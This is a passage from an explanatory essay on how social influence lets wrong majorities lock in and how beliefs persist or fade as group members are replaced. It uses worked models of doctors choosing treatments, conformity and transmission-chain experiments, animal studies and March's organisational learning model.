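The number *b* sets how steeply the curve rises. When *d* is 0.2, lock-in becomes possible once *b* exceeds about 3. By then social influence is so strong that nearly everyone ends up with the same option. A jump in the curve can hold a narrow majority in place, which a smooth curve like this one can't. Such a majority can look close to collapse because newcomers see many people on the other side, but its share stays the same.

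### A worked threshold

The second theorem gives the number of majority-followers it takes to lock in an error. The following example applies it to invented numbers. Treatment A is the worse treatment. A share *c* of newcomers are majority-followers, and the rest are evidence-evaluators who are right 70 percent of the time. When A is behind, only the evaluators who misjudge the evidence choose it, so f(x) is 0.3(1 − c). When A is ahead, all the followers choose it as well, so f(x) is 0.3(1 − c) + c.

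The jump M is therefore *c*. If followers toss a coin when the treatments are tied, A's probability at that point is 0.3(1 − c) + 0.5c, which gives

d = 1 − 2 × [0.3(1 − c) + 0.5c] = 0.4(1 − c)

Lock-in is possible when c > 0.4(1 − c), or when *c* is above 2/7 (about 29 percent). If 20 percent of newcomers are majority-followers, only 44 percent of all newcomers choose A even when it is ahead, so any majority for A gradually disappears. If 40 percent are majority-followers, 58 percent of all newcomers choose A when it is ahead and 18 percent choose it when it is behind. The department can therefore settle with either 58 percent using the worse treatment or 82 percent using the better one.

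The theorem establishes only that lock-in can happen. In this example it is also possible to calculate how often it does, because the next choice depends only on which treatment is ahead. With 40 percent majority-followers, a lead of one for A grows with probability 0.58 and shrinks with probability 0.42. Its chance of never disappearing is 1 − 0.42/0.58, or about 28 percent. For B, which gains with probability 0.82 when it is ahead, the figure is 78 percent. From a tie, the next doctor chooses A with probability 0.38 and B with probability 0.62, so the chance that A ends up with the lasting lead is

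(0.38 × 0.28) / (0.38 × 0.28 + 0.62 × 0.78) ≈ 0.18

| Share of majority-followers | Share using the worse treatment if it locks in | Share using the better treatment if it wins | Chance of lock-in, starting from no choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Impossible | 76% | 0% |
| 30% | 51% | 79% | 3% |
| 40% | 58% | 82% | 18% |
| 60% | 72% | 88% | 34% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | 43% |

Majority-followers make the average doctor more likely to choose the better treatment, but they also make the department more likely to have a majority for the worse one. If 40 percent of the doctors in a large department follow the majority, the average doctor picks the better treatment about 75 percent of the time, counting both the cases where the majority is right and those where it is wrong. That compares with 70 percent if everyone evaluated the evidence alone. But the majority favors the worse treatment 18 percent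 of the time in the department with followers, and almost never in a large department without them.

The risk is much greater when newcomers join a group that has already made the mistake. Suppose nine doctors use A and three use B, as in the earlier example, and A is worse. If 40 percent of new doctors are majority-followers, A has an 88 percent chance of keeping its majority in the long run. If only 20 percent are, B is certain to catch up, after about 50 new doctors on average.

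A locked-in majority also gets harder to dislodge over time, although its share of the department doesn't grow. At 58 percent, A leads by about 16 after a hundred choices and by about 160 after a thousand. A few choices against A could easily erase a lead of two, but a lead of 16 has less than a 1 percent chance of ever disappearing. The cascade discussed earlier was fragile because the doctors knew how little evidence supported it. Majority-followers don't consider the evidence at all, so a trial can change the outcome only by influencing the evaluators.

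The share of majority-followers a group can tolerate depends on how well the others judge the evidence. If evidence-evaluators are right with probability *q*, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2*q*), which is about 17 percent when *q* is 0.6, 38 percent when it is 0.8 and 44 percent when it is 0.9. The threshold never exceeds one half, so once most newcomers are majority-followers, even perfect evaluators can't guarantee that the group will correct an error.

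The same curve could arise without two types of people. If every doctor in the department followed the majority 40 percent of the time and judged for herself otherwise, f(x) and the risk would be the same. Gelastopoulos and colleagues also point out that people's responses can average out to a smooth curve if their thresholds for following differ, with some following when a third of the group agrees and others only when two thirds do. The curve jumps when many people have the same threshold, and one half is an obvious one for them to share.

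### Three experiments

Van de Rijt uses Asch's experiments to argue that a false majority could not easily sustain itself. When everyone before them gave a wrong answer, Asch's participants gave it 37 percent of the time. That is far below the wrong answer's 100 percent share of the earlier answers, so a sequence of such people would soon return to the right line. Efferson and colleagues caution that these experiments can't isolate the response to the majority, because participants could also see the lines. Lock-in, however, depends on the combined effect of evidence and social influence.

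Van de Rijt tested this with longer sequences than earlier researchers. More than 5,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, answered seven questions, mostly about which of two pictures, pieces of music or household objects they preferred. Among people who answered alone, between 31 and 41 percent chose option A. Van de Rijt showed other people tallies that included fake early votes, which gave A a head start of about 93 percent.

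The group corrected itself on all seven questions. The first hundred people chose A about half the time, more than they would have alone but much less than 93 percent. The next hundred saw a smaller lead and chose A somewhat less often, and later people consistently preferred B. By the end, A's share of all real choices was between 34 and 43 percent, close to its share when people had no social information.

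In a further condition, people could choose only between options that two randomly selected earlier people had picked. If both had picked A, the computer recorded A automatically. Here A locked in on two of the seven questions. The influence curve shows why this happens so easily. If people who see both options choose A with probability *r*, then

f(x) = x² + 2x(1 − x)r

This is greater than *x* whenever *r* is above one half, so even a slight preference for the popular option is enough. Van de Rijt concludes that researchers should look for the causes of lock-in mainly in limits on what people can choose, such as a pharmacy stocking only treatment A.

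In an experiment that Macy and colleagues published in 2019, lock-in occurred in at least one of eight groups for 19 of 20 statements on social issues. Here lock-in means that the party less inclined to support a statement without social influence ended up supporting it more than the other party did. American participants said whether they were Democrats or Republicans and then whether they agreed with each statement. Before answering, they learned which party's supporters had agreed with it more often so far, but not by how much. The groups went through the statements separately, so each built up its own history.

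The design partly explains the difference. Participants didn't know the size of a lead, so they had to respond to tiny and huge leads in the same way, and all of the social influence appeared as a jump. The jump was often very large, between 13 and 70 percentage points. Participants were also matching their own party and distancing themselves from the other, which differs from following the majority of a whole group.

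The remaining experiment used questions with right and wrong answers. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Vincenz Frey and van de Rijt paid people for correct answers to visual puzzles and questions about art and geometry. Each person saw how many earlier people in the group had chosen each answer. According to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary by the European University Institute, groups of 100 corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones an early wrong majority survived to the end.

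Frey and van de Rijt also ran a laboratory version. As in the worked example, seeing others' answers made individuals more accurate on average but majorities less accurate. The paper's appendix lists the number of correct majorities in each of eight sessions for the 25 questions that most people answered correctly alone. Groups whose members answered independently produced 179 correct majorities out of 200, and groups whose members saw earlier answers produced 160.

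The appendix also uses a logistic curve to show why a question's difficulty matters. At one moderate strength of social influence, a question that 30 percent of people get wrong when answering alone has a single stable outcome, in which nearly everyone is correct. If 40 percent get it wrong when answering alone, there is also a second stable outcome, in which only 19 percent are correct.

### How well the theorems predict lock-in

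Gelastopoulos and colleagues estimated M and *d* for all 57 questions and statements in the three experiments. They counted a case as lock-in if the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one group.

| Experiment | Questions or statements | Number with lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Van de Rijt | 7 | 0 |
| Macy and colleagues | 20 | 19 |
| Frey and van de Rijt | 30 | 12 |

Lock-in occurred in 27 of the 28 cases where M was greater than *d*, and in 5 of the 29 where it was not. The theorem does not cover the second group, so the low count in that group is an empirical finding. It suggests that lock-in rarely happened in these experiments without a large response to narrow majorities. The result was similar when Gelastopoulos and colleagues used one part of the data to estimate the curves and another to look for lock-in.

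This account would explain the contrast between the experiments. In van de Rijt's experiment, the probability of choosing A rose by 7 to 23 percentage points around the halfway mark for five of the seven questions. But the questions with the largest jumps also had large differences in appeal between the options, so the jumps weren't big enough to cause lock-in. Gelastopoulos and colleagues argue that some questions would probably have locked in if the options had been more evenly matched.

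However, 27 out of 28 overstates how well the theorem predicts permanent majorities. Frey and van de Rijt's larger groups had only 100 members each. Gelastopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the final majorities might have reversed later, and others could be due to chance. Suppose 48 percent of people would choose A alone and nobody influences anyone else. A would still win a majority in about three out of ten groups of 100, and with ten groups it would almost certainly win at least one. M is most likely to exceed *d* when the options are this evenly matched, so in some of the successful predictions, A may have been likely to win at least one group even without social influence. Van de Rijt's sequences were much longer, but they contain no lock-in.

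The estimates of M and *d* are also approximate. Gelastopoulos and colleagues measured M as the rise in the curve between two ranges, 40 to 50 percent and 50 to 60 percent, so a steep but smooth rise would look like a jump. They based *d* on what people chose when they answered alone, which can make lock-in look less likely than it is. Suppose the majority-followers in the worked example would also be right 70 percent of the time if they judged alone. The measured *d* would then be 0.4 regardless of how many majority-followers there were. M would not exceed *d* until they made up 40 percent of newcomers, although lock-in is possible from 29 percent. This might explain some of the five cases of unexpected lock-in.

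*How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, by Yang and Grenier, provides some independent support. In their model, people combine their own judgement with an S-shaped response to the majority, and a group has one possible outcome when social influence is weak but two when it is strong. They reanalysed data from four experiments, two of them by Frey and van de Rijt, using questions that 40 to 60 percent of people answered correctly on their own. They found signs in some of the experiments that groups had split between two outcomes, as the model predicts.

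### Locking in the truth

Lock-in in these experiments doesn't always mean a group was wrong. Van de Rijt's questions were mostly matters of taste, and the statements in the political experiment had no correct answer. Even in the trivia experiment, Gelastopoulos and colleagues defined the less appealing answer as the one fewer people chose when answering alone, whether or not it was correct.

For five of the 30 trivia questions, most people in the independent groups of 100 gave the wrong answer. One was about the size of a square inside a diagram, and 85 percent got it wrong. On such questions the less appealing answer is correct, so a lasting majority for it is correct too. Social influence made outcomes less predictable, which helped when the predictable outcome was wrong. According to the appendix, 30 percent of the groups of 100 reached a correct majority on these questions when people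 could see earlier answers, compared with 9 percent when they couldn't.

The same reasoning applies to the department. If the published trials mislead most doctors who read them, evidence-evaluators will steadily push the department towards the worse treatment. An early chance lead for the better treatment could survive if enough majority-followers then joined, but nobody could count on this. Majority-followers preserve whichever lead they find, and when most people judge correctly on their own, early leads are more often right than wrong.

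The 29 percent threshold is more worrying if many people behave like majority-followers, and the experiments suggest that the number who do varies with the question. In the trivia experiment, the jump exceeded 15 points for only 8 of the 27 questions with enough data. It was largest for geometry, where many people lacked the knowledge to work out the answer, and smallest for the visual puzzles, which needed no special knowledge. This fits Morgan and colleagues' finding that people conformed disproportionately only when they were unsure.

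If the largest jump in van de Rijt's experiment, 23 points, came entirely from majority-followers, lock-in would be possible only when evidence-evaluators were right less than 65 percent of the time. A department where 70 percent of doctors would choose correctly on their own would recover from an early wrong majority, but one where only 60 percent chose correctly might not. However, the participants were strangers answering questions online, with no rank or reputation at stake. People can respond far more strongly to which side is ahead when the sides are groups they identify with, as the much larger jumps in the political experiment show.

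## Experiments that replace group members one at a time

In the experiments on influence curves, an early choice stayed in the tally permanently. In a real department, the doctors who first settled on treatment A eventually leave, and people who joined later train the newcomers. Psychologists replace the members of a laboratory group one at a time to find out whether a belief can outlast the people who started it.

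### The replacement method

*The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) traces the method to a 1956 paper by Gerard and colleagues. A small group repeatedly performs a task or answers a question. After each round, the longest-serving member leaves and a newcomer who knows nothing about the earlier rounds joins. Each replacement counts as one generation, so a group of four has no original members left after four generations.

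Experimenters often plant the belief they want to study by filling most of the first group with confederates, who pose as participants but give prearranged answers. After the last confederate leaves, the belief can survive only if participants pass it on to each other. The experimenters can measure how much of it remains by comparing the group's answers with those of people who never heard the planted belief.

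### Jacobs and Campbell's experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind is Jacobs and Campbell's, from 1961. It used an illusion that Muzafer Sherif had described in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935). A small stationary light in a dark room seems to move because the viewer has nothing to compare its position with. People usually see it move a few centimetres. When Sherif's confederates said it had moved much further, most participants gave estimates similar to theirs.

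The movement is an illusion, so participants cannot measure it and each has only a personal impression of it. This gives them some reason to trust one another's judgments. Asch's participants had less reason to trust the others, because they could plainly see which line was correct.

Jacobs and Campbell began with small groups made up mostly of confederates, who gave exaggerated estimates aloud, and the real participants went along with them. The researchers then replaced the confederates one at a time, followed by the participants. According to Mesoudi and Whiten, the exaggeration was still detectable about four or five generations after the last confederate left. Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004), in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, describe the decline as gradual. Eventually the groups gave much the same estimates as groups that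 had never included a confederate.

Newcomers can pass on an arbitrary belief without meaning to. In a group of four, by the fourth generation without confederates, no member has met a confederate, so they must have learned any remaining exaggeration from other participants.

Jacobs and Campbell also found that social influence did not preserve the belief. Their explanation, quoted in Caldwell and Eve's *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (2014), was that arbitrary traditions give way to "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". Jacobs and Campbell concluded that any belief that persists in a culture, even a superstition, must have some inherent value.

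That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the planted estimates contradicted what every newcomer saw. A false belief that newcomers have no reason to doubt might last as long as a useful one.

### Why the exaggeration faded

Some simple arithmetic shows how people can be strongly influenced by a group and still fail to preserve its belief. Suppose a group of four starts with three confederates, who all exaggerate by the same amount. Each newcomer hears the other three members, settles on an estimate somewhere between her own impression and their average, and then sticks to it. If *w* is the weight she gives to the others, the exaggeration of the *n*th newcomer is

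xₙ = w × (xₙ₋₁ + xₙ₋₂ + xₙ₋₃) / 3

The table gives each newcomer's exaggeration as a percentage of the confederates'.

| Newcomer | Weight on others: 50% | Weight on others: 80% | Weight on others: 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 4th (the first to meet no confederates) | 21% | 59% | 89% |
| 8th | 6% | 39% | 80% |
| 20th | Less than 1% | 10% | 59% |

Even if newcomers give the group's view 80 percent of the weight, the exaggeration halves about every six replacements. Each newcomer moves the group's view slightly towards what she sees, even though nobody rejects it. The exaggeration lasts forever only if newcomers ignore their own impressions. Likewise, people who copy one random colleague can't keep a wrong majority in place if some newcomers judge for themselves.

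A doctor choosing between two treatments can't compromise in this way. If she doubts treatment A but prescribes it anyway, the next newcomer sees the prescription but not her doubts. A belief about treatments could therefore last longer than an estimate of how far a light moved.

### Beliefs that newcomers resist

In this arithmetic, a large exaggeration fades at the same relative rate as a small one. But in 1976 MacNeil and Sherif tested norms that varied in how arbitrary they were, and found that the more arbitrary ones faded faster. Newcomers probably give less weight to a group whose answers are very far from what they themselves see.

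Newcomers may also resist a planted view because of attitudes they already hold. In *Personality and Attitude Change Through Normative Pressure*, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, Colman (1968) applied the method to students' attitudes towards Black South Africans under apartheid. Group members took turns saying aloud whether they agreed with a series of statements. The confederates gave extremely favourable answers in four groups and extremely hostile ones in four others.

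The two sets of groups differed clearly in the second generation, but the gap then shrank. It was no longer statistically significant by the fifth generation, the first with no confederates in any group. The planted attitudes may have faded faster than Jacobs and Campbell's estimates did, but with only four groups of each kind, Colman could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The two planted views also had unequal effects. Across all generations, participants in the favourable groups averaged 14.3 out of 24, where higher scores meant more favourable attitudes. Students who answered alone in writing averaged 9.8 and participants in the hostile groups averaged 10.6, so the hostile confederates did not lower scores on average. Participants in the groups had to answer aloud, so their scores reflect what they were willing to say, which may not be what they believed.

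A tradition introduced by experimenters can last when newcomers have little reason to abandon it. Caldwell and Eve describe a 1971 experiment in which Weick and Gilfillan taught groups different strategies for the same task. Groups passed on an effective strategy faithfully for several generations but quickly abandoned a more complicated one. The experimenters chose both strategies, so a tradition with an arbitrary origin can survive if it works and is easy to use. Groups may have dropped the complicated strategy because newcomers disliked it or because it was harder to teach.

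### Beliefs that newcomers can test

When a group can measure how well its methods work, its traditions tend to improve. In *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Millen (2008) asked ten chains of ten people to make paper planes that would fly as far as possible. Each person watched earlier members for five minutes and then had five minutes to build. The first person's plane flew 2.3 metres on average and the tenth person's 7.1 metres. Another ten chains built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay, and the average height rose from 34 to 53 centimetres.

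Planes from the same chain looked more alike than planes from different chains, so people were copying. But planes from different chains also became more alike as the chains went on. The chains seem to have been converging on designs that flew well, which would gradually erase differences due only to who went first.

Caldwell and Eve tested whether people keep a tradition longer when they think its results are hard to predict. They showed the first person in each chain photographs of two spaghetti towers, either both cubic or both tripods. Later participants saw photographs of the two most recent towers in their chain. Everyone had seven minutes to build and earned 50 pence for every 10 centimetres of height.

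In half the chains, participants also heard that their tower would undergo five minutes of structural tests before anyone measured it. The experimenter actually sat beside the tower and waited without testing it, so the two conditions differed only in what participants believed about the risk of trying something new.

People who expected the tests copied more. Their towers shared 53 percent of their features with the towers they had seen, compared with 39 percent in the other condition. The third, fourth and fifth builders saw the original design only if someone before them had copied it. Their towers still resembled it more than would be expected by chance, but only in the chains whose members expected tests.

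This experiment is the clearest evidence that a tradition lasts longer when newcomers can't easily predict what will happen if they depart from it. Participants never met the people they copied, so a wish for approval is an unlikely explanation. The experiment was small, however, with 18 chains of five in the main analysis. Caldwell and Eve also expected people who could judge the results to abandon the cubic design sooner, because tripod towers were taller, but they found no such difference.

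### When groups fail to check

Baum and colleagues varied how much a group could lose by following the worse tradition. In their experiment, 278 students at the University of California, Davis, solved anagrams in groups of four. Before each anagram, the group had to agree on a red or a blue card. A red card paid each member 10 cents, while a blue card paid 25 cents but made the group wait one, two or three minutes. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations.

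An anagram took about a minute to solve, so in 12 minutes a person could earn about $1.20 from red cards. Blue cards would bring in about $1.50 with a one-minute wait, $1.00 with a two-minute wait and 75 cents with a three-minute wait.

The groups generally moved towards the more profitable colour, and did so more reliably when the difference in earnings was larger. With a three-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With a two-minute wait, most preferred red, but two later shifted heavily towards blue for a time. With a one-minute wait, groups had only a weak preference for blue and often switched colours, because anagram-solving times varied so much that they hid the small difference in earnings.

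In earlier trial runs with a two-minute wait, two groups chose only blue. When the experimenter eventually made them try red, they usually failed to notice that it involved no waiting and went straight back to blue. At least half of all participants wore watches, yet few seriously tried to time the waits. A belief can therefore survive because nobody checks it, even when checking would be easy.

It is less clear that these two groups were locked in. Blue's larger immediate payment attracted many groups at the start, and it might have attracted people working alone too. Baum and colleagues did not test people working alone, an omission that Mesoudi and Whiten criticise in several replacement experiments.

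### What members tell newcomers

Jacobs and Campbell's participants passed on a belief just by stating their estimates. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, group members also instructed newcomers, usually as soon as the newcomers sat down. Most of what members told them was accurate, such as that a blue card paid 25 cents but led to a wait. Some of it was false, such as that the wait lasted five minutes. Occasionally a member simply told the newcomer to choose red.

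False statements made up about 10 percent of the instructions when the wait was two or three minutes, compared with 4 percent when it was one minute. Baum and colleagues suggest that members may have exaggerated to win newcomers over quickly, since the group couldn't continue until everyone agreed. They didn't record whether newcomers resisted, so this remains a guess. Many of the exaggerations would have steered newcomers towards red, which was the better choice at the longer waits.

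Some groups chose the less popular colour once at the start of a generation, which let the newcomer see the alternative for herself. They did this in 13 of 72 generations with a three-minute wait. It cost them a little money but gave the newcomer private evidence for judging what the others had told her.

Advice can make a tradition more stable than example alone. In a 2003 experiment by Schotter and Sopher, which Mesoudi and Whiten describe, successive pairs of people played a game in which both earned money only if they made the same choice. One choice paid the first player more, and the other paid the second more. When pairs received advice from the previous pair, they kept to the same choice for long periods, with brief bursts of change. When they saw only a record of earlier choices and payments, no stable convention formed. However, players in this game gain from coordinating, unlike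 people judging how far a light moved or which drug works better.

A group's apparent authority can also slow the decline. Lynne Zucker repeated Jacobs and Campbell's experiment in 1977, but told participants they belonged to an organisation. According to Mesoudi and Whiten, newcomers then passed on the planted estimates significantly more faithfully. In a 1987 review, Zucker describes an institutional practice as a rule-like part of a formal structure that does not depend on particular people.

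The light looked the same as before, so the instructions must have changed how newcomers treated the other members' answers. Mesoudi and Whiten suggest that conformity may be especially strong within an explicit group. But participants may also have assumed that an organisation had good reason for its estimates, which would be informational influence. Either way, the result shows that people can rely less on their own perception when a belief seems to belong to an institution.

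### Migrants in other species

Some wild animals change groups, so biologists can see whether migrants adopt local habits. In a 2013 study of vervet monkeys, van de Waal and colleagues taught groups to prefer one of two colours of maize by making the other colour taste bitter. Later they offered both colours without the bitter taste. Young monkeys and males arriving from other groups adopted the local preference, even though some of the males had learned the opposite one in their previous groups.

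Van Leeuwen and Haun (2014) argue in *Conformity without majority?* that the monkeys may not have been following the majority, since ordinary social learning could produce the same result. A migrant who copied one resident at random would usually pick up the common preference. Migrants might also trust any local animal more than their own experience because they are in an unfamiliar place. Van de Waal and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for majority-copying was circumstantial.

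Rats will copy a single rat that eats a food they have found unpalatable, so it doesn't take a majority to make them override their own experience. Chimpanzees kept to their own method after seeing most of their group use a different but equally rewarding one. The best evidence of conformity that van Leeuwen and Haun found outside primates came from sticklebacks, fish that switched feeding places more readily as the majority against them grew.

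A 2015 study of great tits near Oxford provides stronger evidence. Aplin and colleagues trained a few wild birds to open a puzzle box by pushing its door left or right, then released them. The trained birds' method spread through each local population and was still the usual one the following year, although many birds had been replaced by then. Birds that moved to a population that used the other method tended to switch. Aplin and colleagues also reported that birds adopted the more common method disproportionately often, which copying one bird at random would not explain. But a bird might respond to how often it sees a method used rather than how many birds use it. A few very active birds could then have more influence than a less active majority.

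Both kinds of learning lead migrants to adopt the local habit, but only disproportionate copying of the majority would tend to restore it after a few residents had abandoned it. These studies also provide little evidence about whether a harmful habit would last. Both colours of maize were edible and both sides of the door gave the same food, so a migrant lost nothing by switching.

### What decides whether a belief lasts

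The experiments suggest that an arbitrary belief survives turnover under two main conditions. Newcomers must find the belief hard to check, and their own perceptions or earlier evidence must not strongly contradict it. Jacobs and Campbell's exaggerated estimates met only the first condition. Nobody could measure the light's apparent movement, but each newcomer saw less movement than the group reported, and the exaggeration faded.

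A doctor can find it very hard to tell from experience which of two treatments works better. Suppose treatment A cures 60 percent of patients and treatment B cures 65 percent. She would need to treat almost 1,500 patients with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. She could work in her department for years without noticing that it had chosen the worse treatment.

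What newcomers learned before they arrived is therefore most likely to change the department's belief in A. If each new doctor has read trials that favour B and gives them some weight, turnover brings in new evidence against A, much as each new participant brought a new impression of the light. If new doctors have read nothing about the question, or have trained in hospitals that also use A, replacing the staff won't correct the mistake.

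## Turnover in organisations and scientific fields

In laboratory replacement studies, the planted belief faded because every newcomer could look at the light for herself. Organisations and scientific fields also replace their members, but they train the newcomers. A doctor who arrives with good evidence for treatment B may give up her opinion during training, before any colleague has learned from it. Turnover can therefore either change a group's beliefs or preserve them.

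### March's model

The organisation theorist James March built the best-known model of this problem in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). It simulates an organisation of 50 people with beliefs about 30 separate facts. Each fact has a value of 1 or −1. For example, 1 could mean that treatment A is better and −1 that treatment B is. At the start, each person is equally likely to believe 1, believe −1 or have no opinion about each fact, so on average people begin with as many false beliefs as true ones.

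The organisation also has what March calls a code, which consists of its rules, procedures and accepted beliefs. A hospital's code would include its treatment guidelines. The code contains no beliefs at the start, and two kinds of learning then take place in every period.

Members learn from the code. Wherever the code has a position that differs from a member's belief, she adopts the code's position with probability p₁, the socialisation rate.

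The code also learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of these better-informed members disagree with the code about a fact, the code may switch to their view. Let *k* be the number of them who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. The probability that the code changes is

1 − (1 − p₂)^k

p₂ is the code's learning rate. If five better-informed members disagree with the code and two agree, *k* is 3. With p₂ at 0.5, the code then has an 87.5 percent probability of changing.

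Nobody in the model gathers evidence about the facts, and members don't learn directly from each other. Knowledge improves only because the code copies the organisation's best-informed members, including some of their mistakes, and everyone else copies the code. Eventually all the members' beliefs match the code. If membership is fixed, beliefs can't change after that, so any false ones remain.

### Fast and slow learners

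March found that organisations ended up with more accurate beliefs when their members learned slowly from the code, and with the most accurate beliefs when the code was also updated quickly.

Suppose a member is right about a fact that the code has wrong. If p₁ is 0.9, she has a 0.1 percent chance of still holding her belief after three periods. If p₁ is 0.1, the chance is 73 percent. The code changes only in response to members who still disagree with it, so fast socialisation often removes a correct belief before the code adopts it.

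The code is usually more accurate than the average member, so someone who adopts its positions quickly soon knows more than someone who holds out. When March mixed fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (p₁ = 0.1), the slow learners contributed most of the improvement in the code, but the fast learners had more accurate beliefs after 20 periods, and only they benefited from being in a mixed group.

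For any given average socialisation rate, an organisation with a mix of fast and slow learners also learned more than one whose members all learned at the same speed. But March points out that individuals have no obvious reason to choose to learn slowly when others are learning fast. Likewise, the doctor in the earlier example had good reason to prescribe A, although doing so hid her evidence from her colleagues.

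### What newcomers add

Turnover can also preserve disagreement. In March's model, each member had a fixed chance of leaving in every period, and people with random beliefs replaced those who left. These recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, so higher turnover always lowered the average member's knowledge.

The effect of turnover on the code depended on the socialisation rate. When members learned slowly, turnover made the code worse, because people left before they had absorbed much and the organisation already had plenty of disagreement. When members learned fast, moderate turnover improved the code. Long-serving members knew more than recruits, but the code already contained most of what they knew, whereas a recruit was occasionally right about something the code had wrong.

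The benefit was much larger when the facts changed. In one set of simulations, each fact had a 2 percent chance of reversing in every period. With no turnover, the code improved at first, then became steadily less accurate until it was no better than chance, because the members had all come to agree and none contradicted it. When each member had a 10 percent chance of leaving per period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

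These results depend on how the organisation recruits. March's recruits were as likely to disagree with the code as anyone picked at random, and he notes that choosing people who already agree with it would make turnover much less useful.

### How well the results hold up

Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt March's model from his written description and ran each simulation 10,000 times, compared with March's 80. They found the same advantages for slow learning and for mixing fast and slow learners. When they later obtained March's program, they found steps that his article doesn't mention, which explained small differences between their numbers and his. *Replicating agent-based models* also examines the differences between the article and the program.

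Changing the starting beliefs had a much larger effect. Chanda and colleagues took the same random starting beliefs and made 15 percent of each member's beliefs false. On average, members started out correct on 28 percent of the facts, incorrect on 43 percent and undecided on the rest. After two periods, the code was incorrect on 84 percent of the facts and correct on only 7 percent. Organisations now did better with more fast learners, but they still ended up correct on less than 40 percent of the facts, compared with more than 70 percent in the original version.

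Condorcet's theorem may explain why such a small change matters so much. Members are now wrong more often than right, so their majority view immediately fills the code with errors, and members who keep learning from it lose much of what they knew. Slow learners are valuable only if their disagreements with the code tend to be informative.

Learning can also be too slow. Mitomi and Takahashi (2015), in *A Missing Piece of Mutual Learning Model of March (1991)*, point out that March left out the slowest and fastest socialisation rates. When they added these, very slow learning often led to lock-in, and the best rate was between the two extremes.

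*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (Rodan, 2005) started from March's original program and examined turnover more closely. In a stable environment, the best turnover rate was about 1 percent per period, or one person in a group of 50 every two periods. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect knowledge, the best rate added about 8 points in stable environments and 42 in changing ones. With enough turnover, fast socialisation went from harmful to helpful, because newcomers kept bringing in disagreement and the organisation needed to teach them quickly.

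Rodan also varied how the organisation chose the people who shape its code. March's model assumes that the organisation can identify members who are better informed than its code, which real organisations often find hard. In a stable environment, Rodan's organisations learned only slightly less when they sometimes promoted people for long service instead of accuracy, because long-serving members knew more. When seniority was the only criterion, they couldn't learn at all. For example, a new doctor who is right about B has no effect on the guidelines if only the longest-serving physicians write them.

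### How long a finite group stays wrong

In March's model, members never look at the facts, so an organisation with fixed membership can stay wrong forever. A group that keeps recruiting some people who evaluate the evidence will eventually correct its error, although this may take a very long time.

In the earlier model, which counted everyone who had ever chosen a treatment, the worse treatment could keep its majority permanently once more than 29 percent of newcomers were majority-followers, because its lead could grow without limit. In a department of fixed size, people who leave no longer count, so the lead cannot exceed the number of members, and a long enough run of newcomers who choose the other treatment can always reverse it.

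In the department of thirteen, ten doctors use A, the worse treatment. At each step, a randomly chosen doctor leaves and a newcomer arrives. Forty percent of newcomers follow the majority among the thirteen, and the rest judge for themselves and are right 70 percent of the time. As before, a newcomer chooses A with probability 0.58 while A is ahead. The number of doctors using A falls if an A user leaves and the newcomer chooses B, which happens with probability 10/13 × 0.42, or 32 percent. It rises if a B user leaves and the newcomer chooses A, which happens with probability 3/13 × 0.58, or 13 percent. Otherwise it stays the same.

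Four falls in a row would leave A with six of the thirteen. The chance of this happening over the next four replacements is only about 0.5 percent, but the department gets many such chances, and A can also lose ground more gradually. Let d be the probability that the number of A users falls from its current level *j*, and u the probability that it rises. The average number of replacements before it first falls from *j* to *j* − 1 is

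Tⱼ = (1 + uⱼTⱼ₊₁) / dⱼ

T₁₀, T₉, T₈ and T₇ add up to about 35 replacements before A loses its majority. If a tenth of the department leaves each year, that takes about 27 years. The table gives the average wait for groups of different sizes, each starting with about 77 percent of members using A.

| Members | 20% majority-followers | 40% majority-followers | 60% majority-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
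| 13 | 14 years | 27 years | 103 years |
| 51 | 15 years | 50 years | 3,300 years |
| 101 | 16 years | 86 years | 490,000 years |

With 20 percent majority-followers, most newcomers choose B even while A is ahead, so A's majority steadily shrinks, and group size hardly affects how long it lasts. With 40 or 60 percent, newcomers tend to restore A's majority, and only an unlikely run of choices can end it. Such runs are much less likely in large groups, for the same reason that 60 percent heads is common in ten coin tosses but very rare in a thousand. At 60 percent, every ten extra members nearly triple the time until A loses its majority.

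A correct majority lasts longer than a wrong one. If ten of the thirteen doctors used B instead, and 40 percent of newcomers were majority-followers, B would keep its majority for about 750 years on average. Over a long enough period, the small department would therefore use the better treatment most of the time. A large group would too, but it might first use the worse one for many generations.

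The calculation of these waits assumes that the evidence never improves. If a new trial raised the evaluators' accuracy from 70 to 90 percent, and 40 percent of newcomers still followed the majority, only 46 percent of newcomers would choose A while it was ahead. A's majority would shrink steadily, and the department would no longer have to wait for an unlikely run. The calculation also assumes that evaluators judge independently, which they would not do if they had all read the same misleading trial.

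### When following the average pays

March's results favour newcomers who are slow to conform. Innocenti and Rozzi (2026), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection*, reach a different conclusion in a model where inaccurate members are more likely to leave.

Their main example is investors judging a firm. In the basic version, the firm does well with a fixed probability in each period, and each investor separately receives good or bad news that is right 75 percent of the time. Every ten periods, some investors drop out and an equal number of new ones replace them. Investors whose beliefs are furthest from the firm's true probability of doing well are the most likely to leave.

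There are five types of investor. Standard investors know how accurate the news is. The other four types treat each item as either 60 or 90 percent reliable:

- Over-confident investors put more trust in news that supports what they already believe.
- Under-confident investors put more trust in news that contradicts it.
- Conformists choose whichever reading brings their belief closer to the population's most recent average.
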